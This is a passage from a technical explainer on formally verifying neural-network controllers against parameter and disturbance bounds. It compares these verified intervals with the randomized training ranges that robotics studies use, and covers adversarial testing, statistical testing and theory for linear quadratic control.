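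Cooke and colleagues also compare two ways of weighting experts, using 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Weighting experts by their performance on the calibration questions scored better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. The score rewards narrow intervals as well as accurate ones, and the performance-weighted combination was somewhat less statistically accurate on questions not used to set the weights. For a safety proof, containing the true value matters more than having a narrow range, so equal weights may be better.

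### Fitting the bound to the tool

The proof applies only if W contains the real disturbance, but too large a bound can make the proof impossible for any controller. For the one-state plant with a limited actuator, this happens above about 0.045. If measurements show disturbances of 0.06, the machine needs a stronger actuator or gentler operating conditions rather than a different W.

A user may be tempted to shrink the disturbance set W until the tool returns "verified". Suppose a tool cannot verify the 1.4 kg drone for an acceleration of 0.88 m/s², the effect of a 10 m/s wind, but succeeds at 0.5 m/s². The proof is valid for the smaller disturbance, but it is not evidence that the wind stays below that level, because 0.5 m/s² was chosen to suit the tool. It should not be presented as the drone's wind allowance, since the assumption about the wind should be set before the proof is attempted.

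A proof that assumes the smaller disturbance bound can still be useful if it changes how people operate the drone. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² corresponds to an airspeed of 7.6 m/s, so the operator could enforce the bound by forbidding flights in which the airspeed might exceed that value.

The user can write down the required bound before running the tool, then search for the largest disturbance the tool can certify and report both numbers, here 0.88 required and 0.5 certified. If the tool finds a violating run at 0.88, the controller needs to be changed. If it returns "unknown", a more precise analysis may be enough to certify 0.88.

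### What a written justification should contain

A reader who wants to apply a proof to a machine needs to know where each bound came from and under which operating conditions it holds. The justification should also state the margin added for errors in the estimate, and whether the proof treats the quantity as constant or varying. If the bound holds only with some probability, the probability and the length of operation belong there as well. For the drone, with invented figures for the motors, the entries could look like this:

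| Quantity | Bound | Source | Operating conditions | Margin | Constant or varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal wind force | Up to 3.8 N | Drag formula at an airspeed of 15 m/s | Wind with gusts up to 10 m/s, flight speed up to 5 m/s, no parcel outside the body | 20% for drag area, 14% for cold air | Varying |
| Mass | 1.39 to 1.61 kg | Scale, and a parcel limit of 0.2 kg | No parcel dropped in flight | 10 g at each end | Constant |
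| Motor gain | 0.92 to 1.08 times nominal | Manufacturer's tolerance of 5% | Battery more than 20% full | 3 percentage points for wear | Varying |

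## How do randomized training ranges compare with verified intervals?

Engineers who train robots in simulation also choose a range for each unknown mass, friction coefficient and force. In a method called domain randomization, they train the network on simulations that use values from these ranges. They have used it to train controllers for far more complicated machines than the pendulums and segways in the proofs above, and some of their ranges are many times wider than the verified ones. However, a training range only describes the conditions simulated during training, without the proof that supports a verified range.

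### Practising on random plants

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe the usual procedure:

1. An engineer builds a simulator and calibrates it against the real machine.
2. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity.
3. At the start of each simulated run, or episode, the program draws a value from each range and keeps it until the episode ends. The network does not receive these values.
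4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ to raise the average reward over many episodes.

If R(θ, p) is the total reward in an episode with parameters p, and ρ is the distribution of p, training tries to maximize

J(θ) = average of R(θ, p) over p drawn from ρ

Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced the name "domain randomization" in 2017. Early projects varied the appearance of simulated scenes to train camera-based drone controllers. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI also varied friction to train a robot hand. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) applied the method to two-legged walking.

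Training programs differ in how often they draw new parameter values. *Learning to Recover* (2025) changes a robot's base mass by up to 5 kg at the start of every 4-second episode, while *GzDRL* (2026) redraws a drone's parameters every ten episodes. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) draws most physical parameters only once for each simulated copy of the robot. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also sets them at the start of training.

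Drawing parameters only once per simulation limits the number of plants the network trains on. *PACE* (2026) trains a four-legged robot in 4,096 simulations at once. If each simulation kept its first draw, the network would train on 4,096 parameter combinations. With eleven parameters, splitting every range in half gives 2,048 combinations of halves, so each would contain about two draws.

Training pushes change during an episode, but they follow a schedule. *Whole-Body Dexterity* pushes the object a robot is handling with up to 20 N for at most 0.2 seconds, with at least 0.75 seconds between pushes. A disturbance set W that contains all forces up to 20 N also allows a push that never stops or one that reverses at every instant.

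### Published ranges

*SSR* (2026), *ViLoMan* (2026) and *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) study humanoid robots. *ODYSSEY* (2025), *ELEVATE* (2026) and *KiRAS* (2026) train four-legged robots, and *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) trains crawling and jumping. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses small test systems such as a pendulum. The last column gives the closest ranges verified for control loops with a neural network.

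| Quantity | Randomized training | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.2 to 1.25 (*SSR*), 0.3 to 1.2 (*ViLoMan*), 0.4 to 2.0 (*ODYSSEY*) | None for ground friction; damping ±5% for carts joined by springs |
| Mass added to the body | −2 to 12.5 kg (*SSR*), −5 to 5 kg (*ODYSSEY*), −1 to 3 kg (*ELEVATE*), −0.5 to 0.25 kg (*KiRAS*) | None for an added load |
| Mass relative to nominal | 0.6 to 1.4 (*Learning When to Act*), 0.8 to 1.2 for each body part (*From Experts to a Generalist*), 0.9 to 1.1 (*GzDRL*) | About 0.8 to 1.33, implied by the pendulum's gain range, but without the effect of mass on friction |
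| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 (*SSR*), 0.9 to 1.1 (*Unsupervised Skill Discovery*) | 0.75 to 1.25 (pendulum), 0.9 to 1.1 (line of vehicles), 0.70 to 1.43 (cart with rigid rod) |
| Pushes | Sudden velocity changes of up to 0.5 m/s (*From Experts to a Generalist*), 0.4 m/s (*SSR*) or 0.1 m/s (*KiRAS*) | Lasting torque of 10% of the motor's limit (pendulum), lasting push of 25% of engine power (mountain car) |

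Training ranges for friction are much wider than verified intervals. In *SSR*, the highest friction coefficient is six times the lowest. Loads also vary widely in training. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. The narrow training range changes the robot's total mass by −5 to +16 percent, while the wide range allows a 20 kg payload, which roughly doubles the mass.

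For motor strength, though, the verified ranges are about as wide as the training ranges, and some are wider. The main difference is that the training programs vary ten or more quantities at once, on much more complicated machines.

The pushes are hard to compare because they have different units. A simulator can model a push by changing the robot's velocity in one step. A verifier would have to treat that change as a jump in the state, whereas a force within W changes the velocity gradually.

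The controllers also differ. The verified pendulum's network has eight neurons and two internal state variables. A walking controller in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) takes 341 inputs at each step, including 208 ground-height measurements. It also has a recurrent memory, and a verifier would have to treat each value in it as another state variable.

A legged robot's contact with the ground probably explains more of the gap than its state dimension does. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has 36 state variables, fewer than the 56 in the verified line of vehicles. But each of its four feet can be on or off the ground, which gives 16 combinations with different equations of motion. If a computed set includes states just before and just after a foot lands, the tool has to follow more than one combination.

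The guarantees also cover different lengths of time. A walking robot has to stay upright for minutes, but Shen and Chou's analysis of six quadrotors covers 2 seconds of flight, and most of the proofs without a time limit assume the system starts close to the target. However, most verified ranges allow for an unknown that changes at any moment, while the training programs usually hold masses and friction constant.

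### A high average can hide failures

Suppose a robot walks on floors whose friction coefficient is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1.2. A slow gait earns a reward of 90 on every floor. A fast gait earns 100 on 95 percent of floors, but on the other 5 percent, where the coefficient is below 0.25, the robot falls and earns 0. The fast gait averages 95, so training favors it. It would fail verification that the robot never falls.

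Maximizing the worst-case reward instead would select the slow gait, because its lowest reward is 90 rather than 0. If floors with so little friction never occur in practice, the slow gait earns 10 fewer points on every run without any benefit.

The drone experiment in *GzDRL*, where a quadrotor balances an inverted pendulum, shows that an average reveals little about the worst runs. One network was trained with the mass, inertia and motor response times varied by 10 percent, and another was trained on fixed values. In 1,000 test episodes with random parameters, the first network earned an average of 643, 46 percent more than the second network's 440, but the standard deviation also rose, from 176 to 232. The average and standard deviation don't show how many runs ended in a crash.

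A proof has the opposite gap. It can establish that no allowed parameter causes a crash without establishing that the controller does anything useful.

### What zero failures can show

Random tests can still support a probabilistic claim. If a controller fails with probability q in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest failure probability that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

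q ≈ 3/N

With no failures in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.03 percent. Showing that the probability meets the aviation requirement of less than one in 10⁹ per flight hour would take about three billion simulated flight hours without a failure.

The rule works equally well for two parameters or two hundred, whereas the computation needed to split a parameter box can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The rule also doesn't require access to the network's weights. But the trial conditions must come from the same distribution as the conditions in real use, and the controller must be fixed before the trials start, so an engineer who retrains the network after a failure has to restart the count.

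A controller that rarely fails under random disturbances can still fail every time under disturbances chosen to defeat it. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* describes four standard push tests on a simulated four-legged robot, with forces of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. None of the tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, so the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure probability for such random pushes. The researchers then trained a second network to choose pushes within the same force limits, and it made the robot fall every time.

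With many parameters, random draws rarely reach combinations in which all of them are extreme. Suppose eleven parameters are independent and uniform. The chance that one draw lies in the outer 10 percent of every range, meaning within 5 percent of one end or the other, is

0.1¹¹ = 1 in 100 billion

A training run the size of *PACE*'s, with 4,096 simulations and 15,000 updates, would make only 61 million draws even if it redrew all eleven parameters in every simulation at every update. The chance of those draws including such an extreme combination is 0.06 percent. Harapanahalli and Coogan's segway proof covers every combination of its eleven errors, including the extreme ones.

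If the parameters are independent, combinations of extreme values are as rare in use as in training, and ignoring them adds little risk. But parameters often change together. Cold weather, for example, can weaken a battery, stiffen a joint and leave ice on the floor at the same time.

### Why robot builders randomize

A simulator can run almost any network on almost any machine. Randomized training does not need bounds on the network, and contact with the ground adds only ordinary simulation steps. Each additional uncertain parameter takes one more random draw per episode.

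The method has also helped on real machines. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) varies four parameters of a cart-pole by 10 percent. Controllers trained without this variation could not swing the physical pole close to upright. In *PACE*, the real robot kept walking under conditions outside the training ranges. This is evidence of robustness, but it does not establish how far outside those ranges the robot can still walk.

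*Learning When to Act* tests randomized training in simulation, with a separate safety layer that can override the network when its predictions look unsafe. For a pendulum with 0.7 times the nominal mass, the layer's activation rate was 30 percent after ordinary training and zero after training with masses from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal.

Choosing the ranges remains difficult because each range changes the resulting controller. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that wider ranges cover larger model errors but make learning harder and can make the controller more cautious. Ranges that miss the real values can be dangerous. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a walking robot that trained with payloads heavier than the real one,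 held its body too high and tipped over. Another robot trained on floors with more grip than real ones and slipped on the real floors.

Verification does not have this problem once the network is fixed, because enlarging P leaves the controller unchanged.

### What theory can guarantee

Chen and colleagues study the gap in total reward between a controller trained on randomized simulations and the best possible controller for the real machine. If each step earns a reward of at most 1, the gap over H steps can't exceed H. They prove that under certain conditions it grows only about as fast as √H, so the average loss per step approaches zero as runs get longer. If there are finitely many simulated machines, and they differ enough for the controller to tell them apart, the gap grows only as (log H)³.

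These results assume that the real machine is one of the simulated ones and that training finds the best controller. They also assume that the machine can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. Without this last assumption, the gap can be proportional to H. A robot that breaks when it falls violates the assumption because no action can repair it, so the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible failures that matter most for safety.

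*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticizes the bound for growing as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. The paper studies an alternative that first fits the parameter distribution to data from the real machine, so that training concentrates on plausible values.

More precise results exist for the linear quadratic regulator. This is a standard problem with a linear plant and a cost that adds up the squares of the state and the control input. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare three ways to design a controller from a limited number of experiments:

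- Nominal design treats the best estimate of the parameters as exact.
- Robust control minimizes the worst extra cost over a set that contains the true parameters with high probability.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a distribution, such as a uniform one on the same set.

With enough data, domain randomization and nominal design both approach the best possible cost at the optimal rate. The proved rate for robust control is slower, but its guarantee can hold with fewer experiments. In one example, the plant is x⁺ = 1.05x + u plus noise, and the coefficient 1.05 is estimated as 1.01. Nominal design gives u = −0.0424x, which leaves a closed-loop factor of 1.0076, so the state grows. Robust control gives a stable loop when it is designed for any set of coefficients between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true value.

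In simulations with three state variables, both robust control and domain randomization needed fewer experiments than nominal design to stabilize the plant. Fujinami and colleagues could prove this advantage only for robust control. For wide distributions, they could not rule out that the randomized controller performs very poorly near the true parameters and well elsewhere.

In this problem, an unstable loop has an infinite long-run cost, so a controller with a finite average cost must stabilize almost every plant in the distribution. Training a walking robot gives no such guarantee, because episodes are short and a fall reduces the reward by only a finite amount.

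Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* that training finds the controller with the best average performance if the sampled plants are similar enough. Even in the most favourable case, their condition requires the matrices of any two plants to differ by less than about two millionths, whereas the training ranges above span 10 percent or more. Training may well succeed far outside the proved limit, but the theorem does not cover those cases.

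*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) gives an algorithm that shortens each update until the new controller stabilizes every sampled plant. The guarantee does not cover plants between the samples. The method also assumes that one linear controller can stabilize the whole family of plants, which is not always possible.

### Controllers with memory

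Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a simple case in which no such controller exists:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

A controller u = kx stabilizes the plant only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, k must be between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 it must be between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single k stabilizes both plants. But a controller that uses the previous state, u(t) = −0.21x(t−1), stabilizes both, and the state eventually shrinks by about 15 percent per step.

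Larger networks with memory can also adapt to the robot they control. A robot's response to its first few steps contains information about its mass and the floor, which a recurrent network can use to adjust later actions. Chen and colleagues therefore treat memory as essential to their guarantees.

Adaptation relies on the past being a good guide to the present. In the example, if the parameter a changes sign at every step, the same memory controller makes the state grow by about 60 percent every two steps, compared with 21 percent without control. Training with one draw of the parameter per episode would never include this case, but a proof that lets the parameter vary over time would have to cover it.

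### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial search uses an optimizer instead of a random draw to search for harmful values. It starts from some p in P, estimates how the outcome changes with p, moves p in the direction that makes the outcome worse, and brings p back into P if it has left.

If the one-neuron loop from the discussion of extreme values has a constant gain between 0 and 1, and x(2) must stay below 0.99, the specification fails for gains between 0.495 and 0.55. A random draw therefore has a 5.5 percent chance of exposing the problem. A search that keeps moving towards larger x(2) reaches the failing gains from any starting point. In problems with several peaks, the search may stop at one that meets the specification, so finding no violation does not prove that the specification always holds.

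The adversary in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* searches over pushes, commands and sensor errors rather than physical parameters. Some of its advantage over the random tests comes from being able to change the force at every control step, whereas the random pushes stayed constant, changed about every two seconds or lasted only 0.2 seconds. A controller trained with random forces of up to 100 N, changing five times per second, withstood larger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary with the same force limit could still make it fail.

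The researchers also attacked the 341-input walking controller that a robot had used in an underground robotics competition. Within the chosen limits, the robot fell when they changed any two of its commands, its sensor readings and the pushes on it, but not when they changed only one. One successful attack combined commands with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, about the largest error they measured on a real robot on flat indoor ground. This attack also worked on the real robot.

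Engineers can train a controller against the attacks they find. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies the same limits to random and adversarial perturbations when training humanoid robots, and reports that the adversarially trained controllers were more robust. But a controller that learns to resist one adversary can still fail against another. In the first experiment of *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, the adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction. After the controller had trained against it, a new adversary made the robot fall by pushing from the other side.

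For small systems, engineers can combine randomized training, adversarial search and a proof, as *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* does for the pendulum. The search can find failures in regions so thin that random samples miss them. The proof also covers the states and disturbances that training and search did not test.

### Testing a randomized controller afterwards

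None of the studies described here trained a network with domain randomization and then used a set-based proof to find the parameter range over which the network is safe.

In the closest work, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) used random tests instead of a proof. They trained four reinforcement learning controllers for a cart-pole and four for a quadrotor, all with domain randomization. Each controller had to keep the state within fixed limits from random starting states, with a failure probability of at most 1 percent at 99 percent confidence. By the same reasoning as the 3/N rule, a controller must complete 459 trials without a failure to pass.

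All eight controllers failed the test. From starting states in the smaller of two regions, the cart-pole controllers broke the limits in 2.6 to 13.7 percent of trials, and the quadrotor controllers in 5.3 to 47.6 percent. Yet the four controllers for each machine had reached similar average rewards in training. The tests varied the starting states, not the masses or friction, so they do not show which parameter ranges the controllers could handle.

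Curcio and colleagues' method adds every failed trial to the training set, retrains the network and restarts the test from zero. The resulting networks passed on regions 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified region for the cart-pole, and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, both tested regions are about 57 percent wider than the certified ones in each direction, since the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve.

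The mathematical certificate covered a linear controller and did not account for nonlinear effects, model errors or disturbances. When the researchers pointed a powerful fan at the real quadrotor, that controller failed, while their two networks completed the course. In this test, a certificate for an exact model gave less protection than random testing and training with noise.

The missing measurement looks feasible for small systems. *Learning When to Act* trains a pendulum controller on masses from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal, and existing verifiers can already analyse pendulums with small networks. One could fix the trained network and use bisection to find the largest mass range that can be verified, as in the searches for certified disturbance sizes. The verified range could be narrower than the training range, either because the controller fails at some masses or because the proof is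 too loose, or it could extend beyond the training range.
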